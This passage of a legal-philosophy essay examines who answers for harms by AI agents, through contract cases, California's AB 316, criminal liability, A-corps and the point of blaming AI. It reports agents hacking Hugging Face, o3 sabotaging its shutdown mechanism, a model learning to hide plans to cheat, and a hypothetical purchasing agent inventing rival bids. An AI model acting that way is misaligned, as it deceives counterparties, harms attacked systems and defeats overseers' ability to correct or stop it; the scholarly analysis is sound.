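Civil courts can often assign liability without finding intent. Rane describes a Canadian tribunal that held an airline liable for information its chatbot had made up. The passenger didn't have to show that the chatbot, or anyone at the airline, had meant to mislead him. A federal court in Florida also allowed a wrongful-death suit over a chatbot, *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), to go ahead. By Gervais and Nay's account, the court focused on the product's design and what the company could have foreseen, and didn't treat the chatbot's lack of consciousness as decisive.

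### What did the programmer know?

A court could instead look for a real state of mind in whoever wrote the program, as the Singapore Court of Appeal (2020) did in *Quoine v. B2C2*. Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with software that Mr Boonen had programmed. He had set the software to offer ether at 10 bitcoin apiece, roughly 250 times the going rate, if the exchange's list of orders became almost empty. In April 2017, a fault on Quoine's side thinned out the list. Quoine's system then closed the positions of some customers who had traded with borrowed money, and bought ether for them at the best available price, which was Boonen's. Quoine reversed the trades, and B2C2 sued.

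Quoine argued that the contracts were invalid because the buyers were mistaken about the price and B2C2 had known or should have known it. But two programs had made the contracts, and no human knew about them at the time. The court reasoned that a deterministic program does only what its programmer has set it to do, so it asked whether the programmer, Boonen, knew or should have known that only someone acting under a mistake would accept such an offer, and whether he was acting to take advantage of that.

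If Boonen had foreseen the type of mistake, even if not the particular one, that would have counted against B2C2. The same was true if he, or whoever was running the software, had learned of a mistake after the programming was finished and left the software running to profit from it. The court accepted that Boonen had chosen the price mainly to protect B2C2 if something unexpected happened, and had barely considered how such a trade might come about, so Quoine's defence failed. Fountain Court's *Major judgment in cryptocurrency case handed down by Singapore Court of Appeal* (2020) reports that a majority of four judges upheld Quoine's liability for reversing the trades.

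The judgment distinguishes inferring knowledge from imputing it. Actual knowledge is what a person really knew, even if a court has to infer it partly from what a reasonable person would have known. Constructive knowledge is what a court imputes to him because a reasonable person would have known it, even if nobody can prove that he did. The dissenting judge, Mance, was less interested in what Boonen knew. According to *Algorithmic Contracts*, he would have allowed a court to set the contract aside if a reasonable person aware of the circumstances would have found it obvious that something had gone fundamentally wrong.

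The majority's method is hard to apply to the negotiating agent. Nobody chose a rival bid of $40,000 the way Boonen chose the number 10, and a language model can respond differently to the same input. The agent also has no single programmer, since the developer's engineers trained the model and the firm's staff wrote its instructions. The court's remarks about the person running the program are more helpful. If the head of purchasing found out in March that the agent was inventing bids, and kept using it because the prices were good, a court that followed *Quoine* could examine that person's state of mind.

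The supplier still shouldn't rely on the law of mistake. The court distinguished a mistake about a contract's terms from a mistaken assumption about the circumstances surrounding it. The supplier knew he was selling for $42,000, and was wrong only about whether he had a competitor. He would do better to claim misrepresentation. In the United States, someone can usually undo a contract they agreed to because of a material misrepresentation, even an innocent one. A claim for deceit requires more, but inventing a competitor can support one. In *Kabatchnick v. Hanover-Elm Building Corp.* (1952), the highest court in Massachusetts let a tenant sue a landlord for falsely claiming to have a higher offer from someone else.

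### The defence that California has abolished

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46* bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" artificial intelligence from asserting as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff". The legislature passed it as Assembly Bill 316, which was enacted on 13 October 2025 (LegiScan, *CA AB316*, 2025) and took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Baker Botts. The law applies only to civil defendants, as stated in *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025), from the Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, who wrote the bill.

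The section doesn't make anyone liable or impute an intention to the AI system or its owner. The supplier would still have to prove his claim. The firm could still present evidence about causation and foreseeability, and argue that someone else, such as the model's developer, was partly at fault.

A firm may not plead that its agent acted on its own, but it may still plead that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. This defence is close to Matthias's original argument for a responsibility gap. It is weak for something as predictable as a false rival bid, but it might work for a kind of harm that nobody has seen before.

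### Suits and investigations in 2026

No court seems to have ruled yet on whose state of mind counts when an autonomous AI agent breaks into a computer system. The attack on Hugging Face may lead to such a ruling.

The obvious criminal statute is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, the main American law against hacking. Among other things, it prohibits intentionally accessing a protected computer without authorisation and obtaining information from it. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) suggests that a company which disables a model's safeguards and leaves it connected to an outside network could be liable under one of the Act's recklessness provisions. But that provision covers reckless damage only when the access itself was intentional, so a prosecutor would still have to identify who intended to enter Hugging Face's systems.

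There is no public evidence that OpenAI's staff intended it, but many of the agents apparently did, judging by what they wrote. To convict OpenAI on that basis, a court would have to treat an agent like an employee whose intention counts as the company's. Here it matters whether the agent actually had an intention, unless the court is willing to convict on an imputed one.

Federal authorities have shown little sign of trying this. The Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026) reported in September that the FBI had not publicly announced any investigation. Its director, Kash Patel, told Congress that the bureau should go after people who create such models "with the intention to commit a criminal act". That standard would not cover companies that never wanted their models to hack anyone.

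Mills (2026) reported on 13 October, in *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law*, that nobody had filed criminal charges. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to extend the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to "AI agent operators". In *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks*, Derek Johnson (2026) describes other legal options that lawmakers and lawyers are considering, including Federal Trade Commission rules.

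States have gone further with civil law. Scripps News' *OpenAI subpoenaed by Alabama attorney general over Hugging Face hack* describes Alabama's investigation into whether OpenAI broke the state's consumer protection laws. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, also subpoenaed the company and said that developers have "a moral and legal responsibility" to make sure their models don't carry out cyberattacks, even during testing. Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* adds that Florida's attorney general has asked for an injunction to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without outside oversight.

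California then sued OpenAI. YAC News' *California says OpenAI lost control of its AI agents* (17 November 2026) reports the state's claim that the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times in testing and missed warnings before the July attack. The Vietnamese newspaper SGGP, relaying NBC News in *Bang California kiện OpenAI vì vi phạm an ninh mạng*, reports that the state also alleges OpenAI admitted those incidents to investigators but disclosed only 27 publicly. The state further accuses the company of deliberately testing risky models in an insecure environment, ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. It has yet to prove these allegations.

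All of them concern what people at OpenAI knew, could have foreseen or chose to do, so California could win without showing that any agent intended anything. Jack Nelson, a lawyer and security chief at the software company Ivanti, told the Los Angeles Times that a tiger's owner is responsible if he leaves its cage unlocked, even if he never wanted it to hurt anyone. The owner's responsibility doesn't depend on what the tiger intended.

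### Who answers for the invented bid?

| Approach | Who answers to the supplier | Whose state of mind matters |
|---|---|---|
| Gervais and Nay | The firm, because the bluff counts as its own misrepresentation | For civil claims, possibly nobody's; for crimes, that of the people who deployed the agent |
| Ayres and Balkin | The firm if it used the agent without reasonable care, and the developer if it designed the agent carelessly | Nobody's, because the standards are objective |
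| *Quoine* | The firm, if whoever programmed or ran the agent knew, or perhaps should have known, that it exploited suppliers' mistakes | The programmer's or operator's, up to the moment of the contract |
| Assembly Bill 316 | Whoever is liable under some other rule, without the excuse that the agent acted on its own | Depends on that other rule |

The supplier should sue the firm for misrepresentation. His best argument is that the firm authorised the agent to bargain and got a lower price because of the agent's false statement. He can make this argument whether the agent has intentions as a realist understands them, only a pattern of conduct, or neither, so long as the court attributes the agent's statements to the firm. The head of purchasing doesn't have to pay merely because she is answerable within the firm. The supplier has a weaker case against the developer unless he can show that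 it designed the model carelessly.

Prosecuting someone for theft by deception would be much harder, because the Model Penal Code requires purpose. If the head of purchasing chose this agent because it bluffs, she had that purpose, and the agent was her instrument. If she knew that it might bluff and used it anyway, she was reckless. If she should have known but didn't, she was at most negligent. In the last two cases, no human had the purpose that the offence requires. The agent may have had it, but only if an intention to deceive can be a fact about an AI agent.

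## Could an AI agent itself be convicted and punished?

If no human had the purpose that theft by deception requires, a prosecutor might consider charging the agent. *Punishing Artificial Intelligence* (Abbott and Sarch, 2019) describes a case in which Swiss police seized a program and the goods it had bought. The program, Random Darknet Shopper, was an art project that spent $100 in bitcoin each week on an online marketplace and had its purchases sent to a gallery. In 2015 it bought Ecstasy and a Hungarian passport. The prosecutor accepted that the exhibit was a reasonable way to start a public debate, and the creators got everything back except the drugs.

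Abbott and Sarch are more interested in cases where nobody set out to buy drugs. Suppose a program that buys necessities for college students learns from its users to interpret "necessities" broadly, and orders Ecstasy, which its developers couldn't reasonably have foreseen. They call this a *Hard AI Crime*, in which a machine does something that would be a crime if a person did it, but no identifiable person acted with criminal culpability. The false bid could also be a Hard AI Crime if nobody at the firm knew that its purchasing agent might bluff.

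### The elements of an offence

*The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) sets out three models of liability. In perpetration via another, a human uses the AI system to commit a crime, much as a thief might send a small child through a window. Bar News' *Machina Sapiens Criminalis* explains that this model doesn't attribute human qualities to the system. Under the natural-probable-consequence model, programmers or users are liable for an offence they should have foreseen. Under direct liability, the AI system itself is the offender.

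Hallevy argues that an AI system can be directly liable if it satisfies every element of an offence, both external, such as making a false statement, and internal, such as intending to deceive. He argues that the law already applies this rule to companies. Abbott and Sarch quote his conclusion that liability "may be imposed upon any entity", human, corporate or artificial. In the preface to a later book, Hallevy calls this an "odd consequence" of the criminal law's present definitions. He suggests that perhaps technological systems shouldn't be liable yet, but thinks their liability is inevitable unless the definitions change.

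The argument depends on how much the internal elements require. Hallevy sets a low bar, treating knowledge as roughly the ability to take in and process facts, and intent as having an aim. The agent must actually have the knowledge and the aim, but it could have both without a humanlike mind. Francesca Lagioia and Giovanni Sartor divided the problem differently in 2020, asking whether an AI system can perform the criminal act, have the mens rea, and possess the cognitive capacities that responsibility requires. They drew on Dennett's intentional stance for the mental states. The stance is less useful for assessing the capacities, because it can predict an agent's behavior equally well whether or not the agent has moral competence.

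Abbott and Sarch require only functional equivalents of mental states for criminal culpability. On the theory they adopt, someone is criminally culpable to the extent that her conduct shows insufficient regard for interests the law protects. If a company learns through its staff that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water and changes nothing, it shows insufficient regard, whatever any individual feels about the town. An AI system that can take account of people's interests and legal requirements, but acts as though they hardly mattered, could be culpable in the same way. Abbott and Sarch insist that this is legal culpability, which need not match moral blameworthiness.

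They also sketch how a court could find that an AI system had a particular mental state. For purpose, they draw on the philosopher Michael Bratman's view that someone who intends a result guides her conduct towards it. A driver who means to hit a pedestrian watches where the pedestrian is going and steers to match, while a driver who merely foresees a collision doesn't. A self-driving car that adjusted its course to make a collision more likely would therefore have the purpose of causing one. For knowledge, they look at whether the system would affirm the fact if asked, revise its plans if it learned the fact was false, and act as though the fact were true.

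The knowledge test is rather bad for the negotiating agent's defense. The agent was instructed to buy as cheaply as possible and had supposedly received a comparable offer at $40,000. A buyer who believed that would have taken the offer, but the agent paid $42,000 instead.

This framework could use expert evidence about the system's code, but Abbott and Sarch say it doesn't have to. They defend its focus on outward conduct partly by arguing that the law shouldn't pry into people's private thoughts. That is a good reason to limit inquiries into people's minds, but a program has no private life to protect. If investigators can read what a model represents about a supplier's beliefs, a court has no obvious reason to ignore that evidence.

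A legislature could try to avoid the question of mental state by creating strict liability offences, which don't require one. People usually object that such offences condemn the innocent, but Abbott and Sarch think this objection has much less force for a machine. However, even strict liability normally requires a voluntary act, and on a common view an act is voluntary only if conscious mental representations guide it. They suggest getting round this requirement by imposing a legal duty on AI systems to avoid certain harms, so that the offence is failing to fulfil that duty. They admit that such convictions might weaken the message a conviction is supposed to send.

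### Would the sentence be a punishment?

Suppose a court convicts the agent and orders its deletion. Writing about autonomous weapons in 2007, Robert Sparrow argued that this would not be punishment, because a machine that can't suffer can't be punished. He concluded that nobody could properly be held responsible for a war crime such a weapon committed on its own. John Danaher argued in 2016 that people want to see wrongdoers get what they deserve, but that robots will increasingly cause harm where no human deserves punishment and the robot is an unsuitable target. He called this a *retribution gap*. One danger is that people will fill it by punishing a human bystander.

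Abbott and Sarch reply that punishment need not be unpleasant for the one who receives it. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart defined punishment as involving pain or other consequences "normally considered unpleasant". The Norwegian court punished the mass murderer Anders Breivik even though he wanted a conviction and a prison sentence to further his political aims. So perhaps deleting an agent could count as punishment even though the agent feels nothing.

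But prison usually does harm the people in it, and we regard it as unpleasant because it sets back their interests. Does an AI agent have interests? Philippa Foot thought that things can be good or bad for a plant because of how its kind lives and reproduces, and Abbott and Sarch suggest that an AI system's functions might give it interests in a similarly thin sense. This standard seems too loose, because a dishwasher also has functions, yet unplugging it isn't a penalty. Joel Feinberg held that real interests are made up of desires and aims, which presuppose something like belief. His account fits punishment better, but it brings back the problem of whether the agent really has desires and aims. If "the agent wants low prices" is only a way to predict what it will do, then "a fine would hurt the agent" is only a way to predict how it would respond to fines.

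They also reply that even if nothing could punish the agent, a court could still convict it, declaring that it broke the law in a way that showed insufficient regard for the supplier. But a conviction also condemns the defendant, and on many accounts it is meant to make him see what he did wrong. The agent could write the supplier a thoughtful apology and still not understand the condemnation, because that understanding depends on sentience and moral competence.

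Monika Simmler and Nora Markwalder (2019) thought this might change. On their account, guilt is something society ascribes to people, rather than a natural property that a court detects in them. Society ascribes it to those whose conduct can call a shared norm into question, and punishes them to reaffirm the norm. A burglar can weaken confidence in property law in a way that a storm can't, because we treat the burglar as someone who ought to respect the same rules as us. If people came to treat robots the same way, robots could become guilty.

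This account of who society treats as guilty explains quite well why legal systems can include companies and exclude infants. But it doesn't establish who should be treated as guilty, so it doesn't help a defendant who says the present practice is a mistake. People once put pigs on trial, and a well-established custom of convicting pigs wouldn't have made them murderers.

### Deterring an agent that deserves nothing

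Elina Sofia Nerantzi and Giovanni Sartor (2024) argue that an AI system that weighs costs and benefits can respond to sanctions even if it can't meaningfully be blamed. For Hard AI Crimes, they would give up on blame and create a system of deterrence separate from criminal law.

We can work out roughly what this would take for the negotiating agent. On the earlier figures, bluffing saves $6,200 more on average than an honest request. If the authorities detect a fraction *q* of bluffs and impose a fine *F* on each, an agent that cares only about money has reason to stop when

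*q* × *F* > 6,200.

If they catch one bluff in twenty, the fine has to exceed $124,000.

This only works if the agent counts the fine as a cost. If its goal is a low price on the invoice in front of it, a fine that the firm pays next year won't affect how it negotiates. The agent also has to know about the rule when it negotiates. Its poor memory needn't prevent that, because it doesn't have to remember an earlier punishment. Somebody could put the schedule of fines in its instructions.

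But someone could more easily instruct the agent not to invent rival bids. Deterring the agent directly makes most sense where its makers and users can't anticipate the harm well enough to forbid it, or where it pursues its own aims despite their instructions. Direct deterrence also suits instrumentalists very well, because a penalty schedule works if the agent behaves as a cost-minimising agent would, whatever else is true of its goals.

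Abbott and Sarch conclude that AI should not be punished, although they think nothing in principle rules it out. One objection is that any guilt the machine seems to have belongs to some human. They reply that a legal system could trace all of that guilt to people only by criminalising every momentary lapse of attention in a software company, which would be intolerably invasive. Another objection is that destroying an AI system punishes its innocent owner. They answer that prison also punishes a convict's children, and that courts could order reprogramming instead of deletion, or require operators to pay into a fund in advance.

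They stop short for practical reasons. Punishing AI would require radical changes to the law, might confuse people about what punishment means, and could lead to demands that machines also receive rights. They think modest changes to the criminal law for people, together with wider civil liability, would bring most of the benefits with fewer drawbacks. This is clearly right for the false bid, because the supplier wants his $8,000 back and deleting the agent wouldn't recover it.

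### Which agent is the defendant?

A criminal charge has to name somebody. The software that sent the false bid could be any of several things.

| Possible defendant | In the false bid case | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | The trained model behind the agent | Other customers use the same model, and their agents may never have bluffed |
| One running instance | The process that wrote the email | It probably ended once the deal closed |
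| A group of instances | All the copies bargaining for the firm | They may not pursue the same goal |
| The system with its tools | The model, its instructions, the email program and the spending cap | The firm may have replaced any of these before the trial |

In the attack on Hugging Face, who would be guilty depends on whether the defendant is the model's weights or each running instance. Most of the agents ran on the same research model, but at least one refused to join in. If the weights are the defendant, the agent that refused is as guilty as the ones that attacked. Treating each instance as a defendant would mean charging hundreds of them, and all had stopped running before anyone could have drawn up a charge.

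Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, distinguish two kinds of identification. *Thin* identification ties each action of an AI system to a human principal. *Thick* identification divides AI systems into separate agents with stable and coherent goals. Holding humans liable requires only thin identification. But a principal can't watch everything an agent does, and to influence the agent directly, the law has to penalize whatever has the goals, which requires thick identification.

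They explain this with the twins Anna and Betty. Whenever either misbehaves, Anna takes the blame. If Betty doesn't care about her sister, punishing Anna does nothing to deter Betty. If both are content as long as one of them gets her way, Anna will happily confess to everything while Betty carries on, so only punishing both will work. Whether the twins count as one agent or two for the purpose of punishment therefore depends on what they want, even though they have two bodies.

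This is much harder with AI systems than with twins. A model can start seventeen copies of itself for one task and consult models from other companies. Developers update a model's weights, and its instructions and memories change too, so it is unclear when one agent has become another. Arbel and colleagues also point out that instances can behave alike while pursuing different goals, or behave differently while pursuing the same one.

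There is a little evidence on whether models treat copies as themselves. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's model o3 sabotaged its shutdown mechanism in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the experimenters told models that they were the only copy and would never run again, those that already resisted shutdown resisted more. Arbel and colleagues think this suggests that at least some models extend their concern to their copies. Another possible explanation is that the models respond to the drama of being told they will never run again. Palisade reported that the increase in resistance was fairly small.

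Christian List's view that agency belongs to the AI system as a whole, rather than to the computer running it, helps with part of this problem. We say that a woman bought a car, not that her brain did. Likewise, the negotiating agent is more than its weights, since the model wouldn't have been bargaining with anyone without its instructions and email tool. List's view therefore favours the last row of the table, but it doesn't settle how many agents there are. If the firm runs forty such systems with a shared memory, each is a whole system, and perhaps all forty together are one too.

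### A company for AI agents to run

Arbel and colleagues leave the counting question unanswered and want the law to create the unit instead. Their proposed *A-corp*, or algorithmic corporation, would be a legal person that humans own and AI systems run. It could hold property, make contracts, and sue or be sued. Its human owners would have to register publicly and would normally risk only what they had invested.

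An AI system could act for an A-corp only by presenting a digital credential. Whoever held the master key could issue tokens with narrower powers, so that one copy could look up prices while another could spend up to $100. Anything done with a valid credential would be the A-corp's act, and the A-corp couldn't argue that a rogue copy had gone beyond its orders. If the negotiating agent had worked this way, the supplier would have known from the first email whom to sue, and nobody would have had to decide which copy wrote it.

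The more ambitious claim is that A-corps would turn into coherent agents on their own. Arbel and colleagues reason as follows.

1. AI systems need resources, above all computing power, to achieve their goals.
2. The A-corp holds those resources, and loses them when it breaks contracts or harms people.
3. So an AI system that controls an A-corp has reason to share control only with systems that have the same goals.
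4. A-corps that share control unwisely waste their assets and go out of business.
5. So the surviving A-corps will mostly behave like single agents with stable goals, and legal penalties will work on them.

They imagine one copy of Claude told to book a flight to Istanbul and another told to book one to Copenhagen. If the first holds the key, it might let the second compare taxi fares to the airport but not buy plane tickets.

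The credentials seem like a good idea even if the rest of the argument fails. The first step is weaker than it looks, because an agent whose only goal is to close today's deal has little use for computing power next month, and many current agents have short-term goals like this. Arbel and colleagues concede in a footnote that an owner whose goals differ from the AI system's might take out all the money and wind up the company, though they think owners of profitable A-corps would often prefer to keep them going. Step four relies on badly run A-corps failing, but they may harm a fair number of suppliers before they do.

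When Arbel and colleagues write that AI systems "want" things, they mean it "in a purely behaviorist sense". They claim that an AI system will act in complex ways that tend to bring about certain results, and will change course when the consequences change. They don't claim that it fears a fine or would feel anything on losing its assets. They cite Dennett, and have built an online simulation where sceptics can watch language models respond to different legal penalties.

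This is an adequate defence of the incentive scheme, since fines work if they change what the A-corp does. The simulation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a model that responds sensibly to a penalty described in a prompt may not respond to the same penalty during a long, messy task. That is a reason to doubt the prediction's accuracy, but it has nothing to do with anthropomorphism.

The reply doesn't apply to crimes that require intent. A court could fine an A-corp for breaking a rule without asking what it wanted, but to convict it of theft by deception, the court would have to find a purpose. With an ordinary company, the court can attribute an employee's purpose to the company. An A-corp's staff are AI systems, so the court would again have to decide whether an AI system intended anything.

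### Statutes that deny AI systems personhood

Some US states have already ruled out convicting an AI itself by denying it legal personhood. A 2022 Idaho statute bars granting personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, inanimate objects and "environmental elements". North Dakota excluded artificial intelligence from its statutory definition of "person" in 2023. A 2024 Utah statute forbids government bodies to grant or recognise legal personhood in artificial intelligence, bodies of water, plants and the weather, among other things.

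Criminal offences generally apply to persons, so a prosecutor in these states would have great difficulty charging the negotiating agent. The statutes don't protect the firm, since the term "person" usually covers companies.

They may not stop an A-corp either, because the legal person would be the company rather than the software that runs it. Other states have moved towards recognising such companies. Arbel and colleagues point to Wyoming and Tennessee, whose statutes recognise decentralised autonomous organisations, which can make decisions through software instead of managers. Abbott and Sarch report an argument by the legal scholar Shawn Bayern that American company law already allows a company with no human members, which a program could direct. If he is right, a state could refuse personhood to every AI system and still have to deal with a company run solely by one.

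### Would a predicted intention satisfy a criminal court?

If a legislature removed these obstacles by giving the negotiating agent a legal identity and assets it works to protect, so that a fine would affect it, the prosecutor would still have to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the agent's purpose was to deceive the supplier. Her evidence would be that attributing this purpose to the agent predicts its conduct extremely well.

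On a strict instrumentalist reading, the prosecutor has shown that it is useful to attribute the purpose to the defendant, but not that the defendant had it. The defence could concede the usefulness and still deny the purpose, and the prosecutor would have nothing more to offer. A jury that convicted on that basis would be finding that it is convenient to regard the defendant as guilty.

The prosecutor has a much better case on the pattern reading, because the claim could turn out to be false. She can also test it in a way that no prosecutor of a human ever could. She can rerun the negotiation a thousand times with the same weights, instructions and tools, changing only whether the supplier can check the story, and the defence can do the same. If the agent stops bluffing whenever a bluff would be pointless, that is better evidence of purpose than most burglary trials produce. If two reasonable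 interpretations fit the results equally well, and only one includes a purpose to deceive, the jury should acquit. The chance to run these tests could also be lost before the trial, since there may be nobody able to run the model once its developer retires it.

Criminal courts don't require brain scans to prove a person's intent, and it would be odd to set a higher standard of proof for machines. A realist would want the prosecutor to show also that something in the network represented the supplier's belief and steered the message, which she might be able to do.

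The wording of the offence is a bigger problem. The Model Penal Code defines purpose as a "conscious object", and the requirement of a voluntary act seems to presuppose consciousness as well. Rerunning the agent many times will not establish that it is conscious. The legislature would have to define purpose for machines by what they do and what they would do in other circumstances, along the lines Abbott and Sarch suggest. Attributions based on the intentional stance could then support a conviction, but for an offence rewritten to fit machines, which would arguably be less serious than the ordinary one.

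## Can blaming an AI agent make sense if it is not blameworthy?

The father who scolds his daughter about the cake does so partly to teach her, and he needn't think she deserves it. If blame can be worthwhile for reasons like this, the supplier might have reason to blame the negotiating agent even if the agent isn't blameworthy and no court could convict it.

### Two kinds of instrumentalism

*Instrumentalism about responsibility* is the view that blame is justified by its effects. It is about when we may blame the agent for trying to get a discount by lying, while instrumentalism about goals is about when we may say that the agent wanted a discount.

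In *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI*, Gogoshin (2024) distinguishes two accounts that justify blame by its effects. On older consequentialist accounts, such as J. J. C. Smart's, blame regulates behaviour because people who expect to be blamed for lying will lie less. Critics complained that this reduces morality to reward and punishment. Manuel Vargas and Victoria McGeer give blame the more ambitious aim of making people more sensitive to moral reasons. A buyer whose suppliers reproach him for bluffing may come to see what is wrong with it, not just that it is unpopular. Anneli Jefferson, who defended a version of this view in 2019, defines responsible agents as those who can develop and maintain moral agency through being held responsible. By her definition, the negotiating agent is responsible only if blame could help it develop and maintain moral agency.

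You can hold either kind of instrumentalism without the other. A realist about goals may think the agent's desire for a discount is a real state of the network, and still want to blame the agent only to change what it does. An instrumentalist about goals may think blame has to be deserved, and conclude that a merely predictive goal can't justify it. Dennett comes close to holding both. He thought we simply hold people responsible, without looking too closely at how far they made themselves who they are, and that we benefit because this leads people to behave more responsibly.

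### Six things that blame does

Altehenger and Menges (2024), in *The Point of Blaming AI Systems*, argue that we have a *pro tanto* reason to blame some AI systems, meaning a genuine reason that other reasons may outweigh. They consider only systems that meet List's condition of intentional agency. Their argument is short:

1. Blaming people has several valuable effects.
2. If blaming a new kind of target would still have enough of these effects, we have a pro tanto reason to blame it.
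3. Blaming AI systems would have enough of them.
4. So we have a pro tanto reason to blame AI systems.

They support the first step by pointing out that philosophers work hard to show that blame is compatible with determinism. If blame did nothing for us, we would be glad to get rid of it.

They spend most of their paper defending the third step by going through the functions of blame. Some of these functions require the agent to respond, while others only require somebody else to hear the blame.

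| Function of blame | Does it depend on the agent's response? | What Altehenger and Menges conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Retribution | Yes, blame has to harm it | Probably fails, and has no value anyway |
| Changing behaviour | Yes, it has to learn | Possible in principle |
| Conversation about the wrong | Only if it is to take part | Works between people |
| Protest | No | Works |
| Signalling commitments | No | Works |
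| Managing relationships | No, but it must be able to keep or breach a standard | Works to an important extent |

They reject retribution partly because they don't think harming the guilty is good in itself, whether the guilty are humans or machines. They also doubt that blame harms AI systems. They think current systems feel nothing, and that even a system with desires might not want to avoid reproach.

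Blame could change an AI system's behaviour in two ways. A human supervisor could read the complaints and adjust the system's priorities, or the system could learn from the complaints itself. Altehenger and Menges think an AI system might even respond to blame better than people do, since it wouldn't suffer from weakness of will or start blaming someone else.

That seems too optimistic. A language model can learn to stop bluffing in the situations it was trained on and still bluff in others. If the supplier's complaint reaches the people who train the model, it works like a bug report, and a calm description of the fault would probably work at least as well as an angry one.

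Altehenger and Menges doubt that current systems can take part in a real conversation about what they did, because the systems can't explain how they reached their decisions and it is unclear whether they can ask for forgiveness. But people still discuss the crimes of American slaveholders and German Nazis, who are now dead, and these conversations help the living understand moral reasons. We can similarly talk to each other about a self-driving car that prioritizes getting its passengers home quickly over pedestrians' safety.

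Blame can also work as protest or as a signal when the one blamed doesn't respond. Someone who protests against a dictator stands up for his victims, even if the dictator never hears about it. Someone who objects to a colleague's racist joke tells the victim that she is on his side, and tells everyone else what she won't put up with. Onlookers can learn from such reactions because they are often almost automatic and therefore hard to fake. Altehenger and Menges imagine a robot waiter that serves white customers first. Anyone who objects aloud shows solidarity with the customers who have to wait, whether or not the robot understands.

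But an audience isn't enough to make blame sensible. If hail ruined a farmer's crop, he could denounce it to his neighbours, but blaming the hail would still be silly. The slaveholders are different because they were capable of answering for what they did, and only death prevents them from replying. Altehenger and Menges can answer that the car, unlike the hail, ranks speed above safety, and that this ranking is objectionable.

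This is a reasonable answer, but it makes protest depend on the goals we attribute. On the pattern reading, there is a fact about which goals the car puts first, and we can protest against that. A strict instrumentalist about goals has more trouble justifying protest, because she thinks the ranking is only a device for predicting what the car will do. She might say that she is protesting against the driving itself, but then it is hard to explain why protesting against the hail wouldn't make just as much sense.

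Blame's role in managing relationships suits her better. Altehenger and Menges take this function from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who understands blame as noticing that someone has damaged a relationship and adjusting one's attitudes to match. Their example is the butler in Kazuo Ishiguro's novel *The Remains of the Day*. If he drew up the staff plan carelessly, his employer might give the job to somebody else. If an AI system took over the plan and neglected it to hunt for bargains online, the employer would stop relying on it too. People similarly adjust their attitudes toward ferry companies, charities and pets.

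Deciding how far to trust someone mostly means predicting what they will do, so a predictive goal is nearly all we need here. If "it will say anything I can't check" predicts the negotiating agent well, the supplier should ask for written proof of rival bids from now on. But he would also stop relying on a scale that kept giving wrong weights, and nobody would say he blamed the scale. Altehenger and Menges would reply that a scale doesn't make decisions and so can't be a party to a relationship. That difference between the agent and the scale doesn't show what blaming the agent would add to being careful with it.

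### Does harmless blame have to be deserved?

Altehenger and Menges say that blame is *fully appropriate* only if it is also fitting and deserved. They don't claim to have shown that AI systems are blameworthy, and they leave open whether any AI system will ever meet that standard, though they mention List's view that nothing in principle prevents it.

On one view, blaming an AI system might be justified even if no AI system is ever blameworthy. Blaming people who aren't blameworthy is usually considered unfair because it hurts them. If blame doesn't hurt an AI system, this objection doesn't apply, and the good that blame does may be reason enough to blame it.

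Altehenger and Menges are right that the supplier can't be cruel to something that feels nothing. But misplaced blame can be false as well as unfair, because people who blame something usually make a claim about it. If the supplier tells his trade association that the agent set out to cheat him, when it had mistaken the firm's target price for a quote, he has misinformed the association even if he has hurt nobody. Strawson's objection to basing blame on its usefulness also still applies. Altehenger and Menges can agree, because they argue only that blaming the agent can be worthwhile, so their argument can't be used to show that the agent is guilty.

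Tigard (2021), in *Artificial Moral Responsibility*, puts less weight on whether an AI system deserves anything than on how and where people direct their practices of holding others responsible. He looks for ways to hold very different things responsible, including machines, but admits that the result departs from the robust responsibility we ascribe to people. He also notes that sanctions are less likely to work on a system more intelligent than we are. So a machine that Tigard would let us hold responsible may still not be blameworthy.

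### Could we do better without blame?

Gogoshin accepts that we can't legitimately hold AI agents responsible, but doesn't think we lose much by this, because blame often fails to do what its defenders want even with people. Someone may keep promises only to avoid reproach, and so learn to care about reproach instead of about the people relying on her. Blame can also hinder recovery from addiction and enforce bad norms as easily as good ones.

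Her favourite alternative comes from the philosopher Bruce Waller's account of Toyota. Managers there used to fire workers for mistakes on the assembly line, so workers hid small faults until they became large ones, and the cars were notoriously bad. The company then began to treat reporting a fault as a contribution and to look for causes in the system as a whole. Waller says this made Toyota's cars reliable, and that a similar change in air traffic control sharply reduced errors.

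Penalties have already taught a model at OpenAI to conceal its plans to cheat, which is something like hiding faults. Training a purchasing agent on angry suppliers' complaints might likewise teach it to tell lies that suppliers don't discover.

Gogoshin wants the people with a legitimate stake in an AI system to control it before anyone deploys it. They would have to know what it does and how often and how badly it fails, and they would have to consent to its use. Their consent should depend on whether the system is needed and serves the public interest. If they accept these risks together, she thinks, they can treat later errors as chances to improve the system.

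This works well on an assembly line, where workers and managers both want sound cars. It fits the false bid less well because the supplier and the firm want different things. The firm gained $8,000 from what the supplier would call a fault, so it may be in no hurry to fix it. Suppliers would also have to be among those whose consent is needed, and it is hard to see why a buyer would volunteer for that. Without blame or a legal claim, the supplier would have little leverage over the firm. Gogoshin's argument is therefore stronger against blaming the agent than against blaming the firm.

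### A robot in a potato field

Many people seem willing to blame machines. *Guilty Artificial Minds* (Stuart and Kneer, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which roughly 60 to 70 per cent of participants were comfortable blaming artificial agents for breaking moral norms. Some studies found that people blamed machines at least as much as humans, while others found that people blamed machines less.

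Stuart and Kneer suspected that the intentional stance was part of the explanation. People use it to make sense of what a robot does, slip from there into crediting the robot with a mind, and then judge it as they would judge anyone with that state of mind. To test this, they wrote a story about Jarvis, who manages potato fields for a farming company called Shill & Co. and uses a new fertiliser that pollutes the groundwater. They varied three things:

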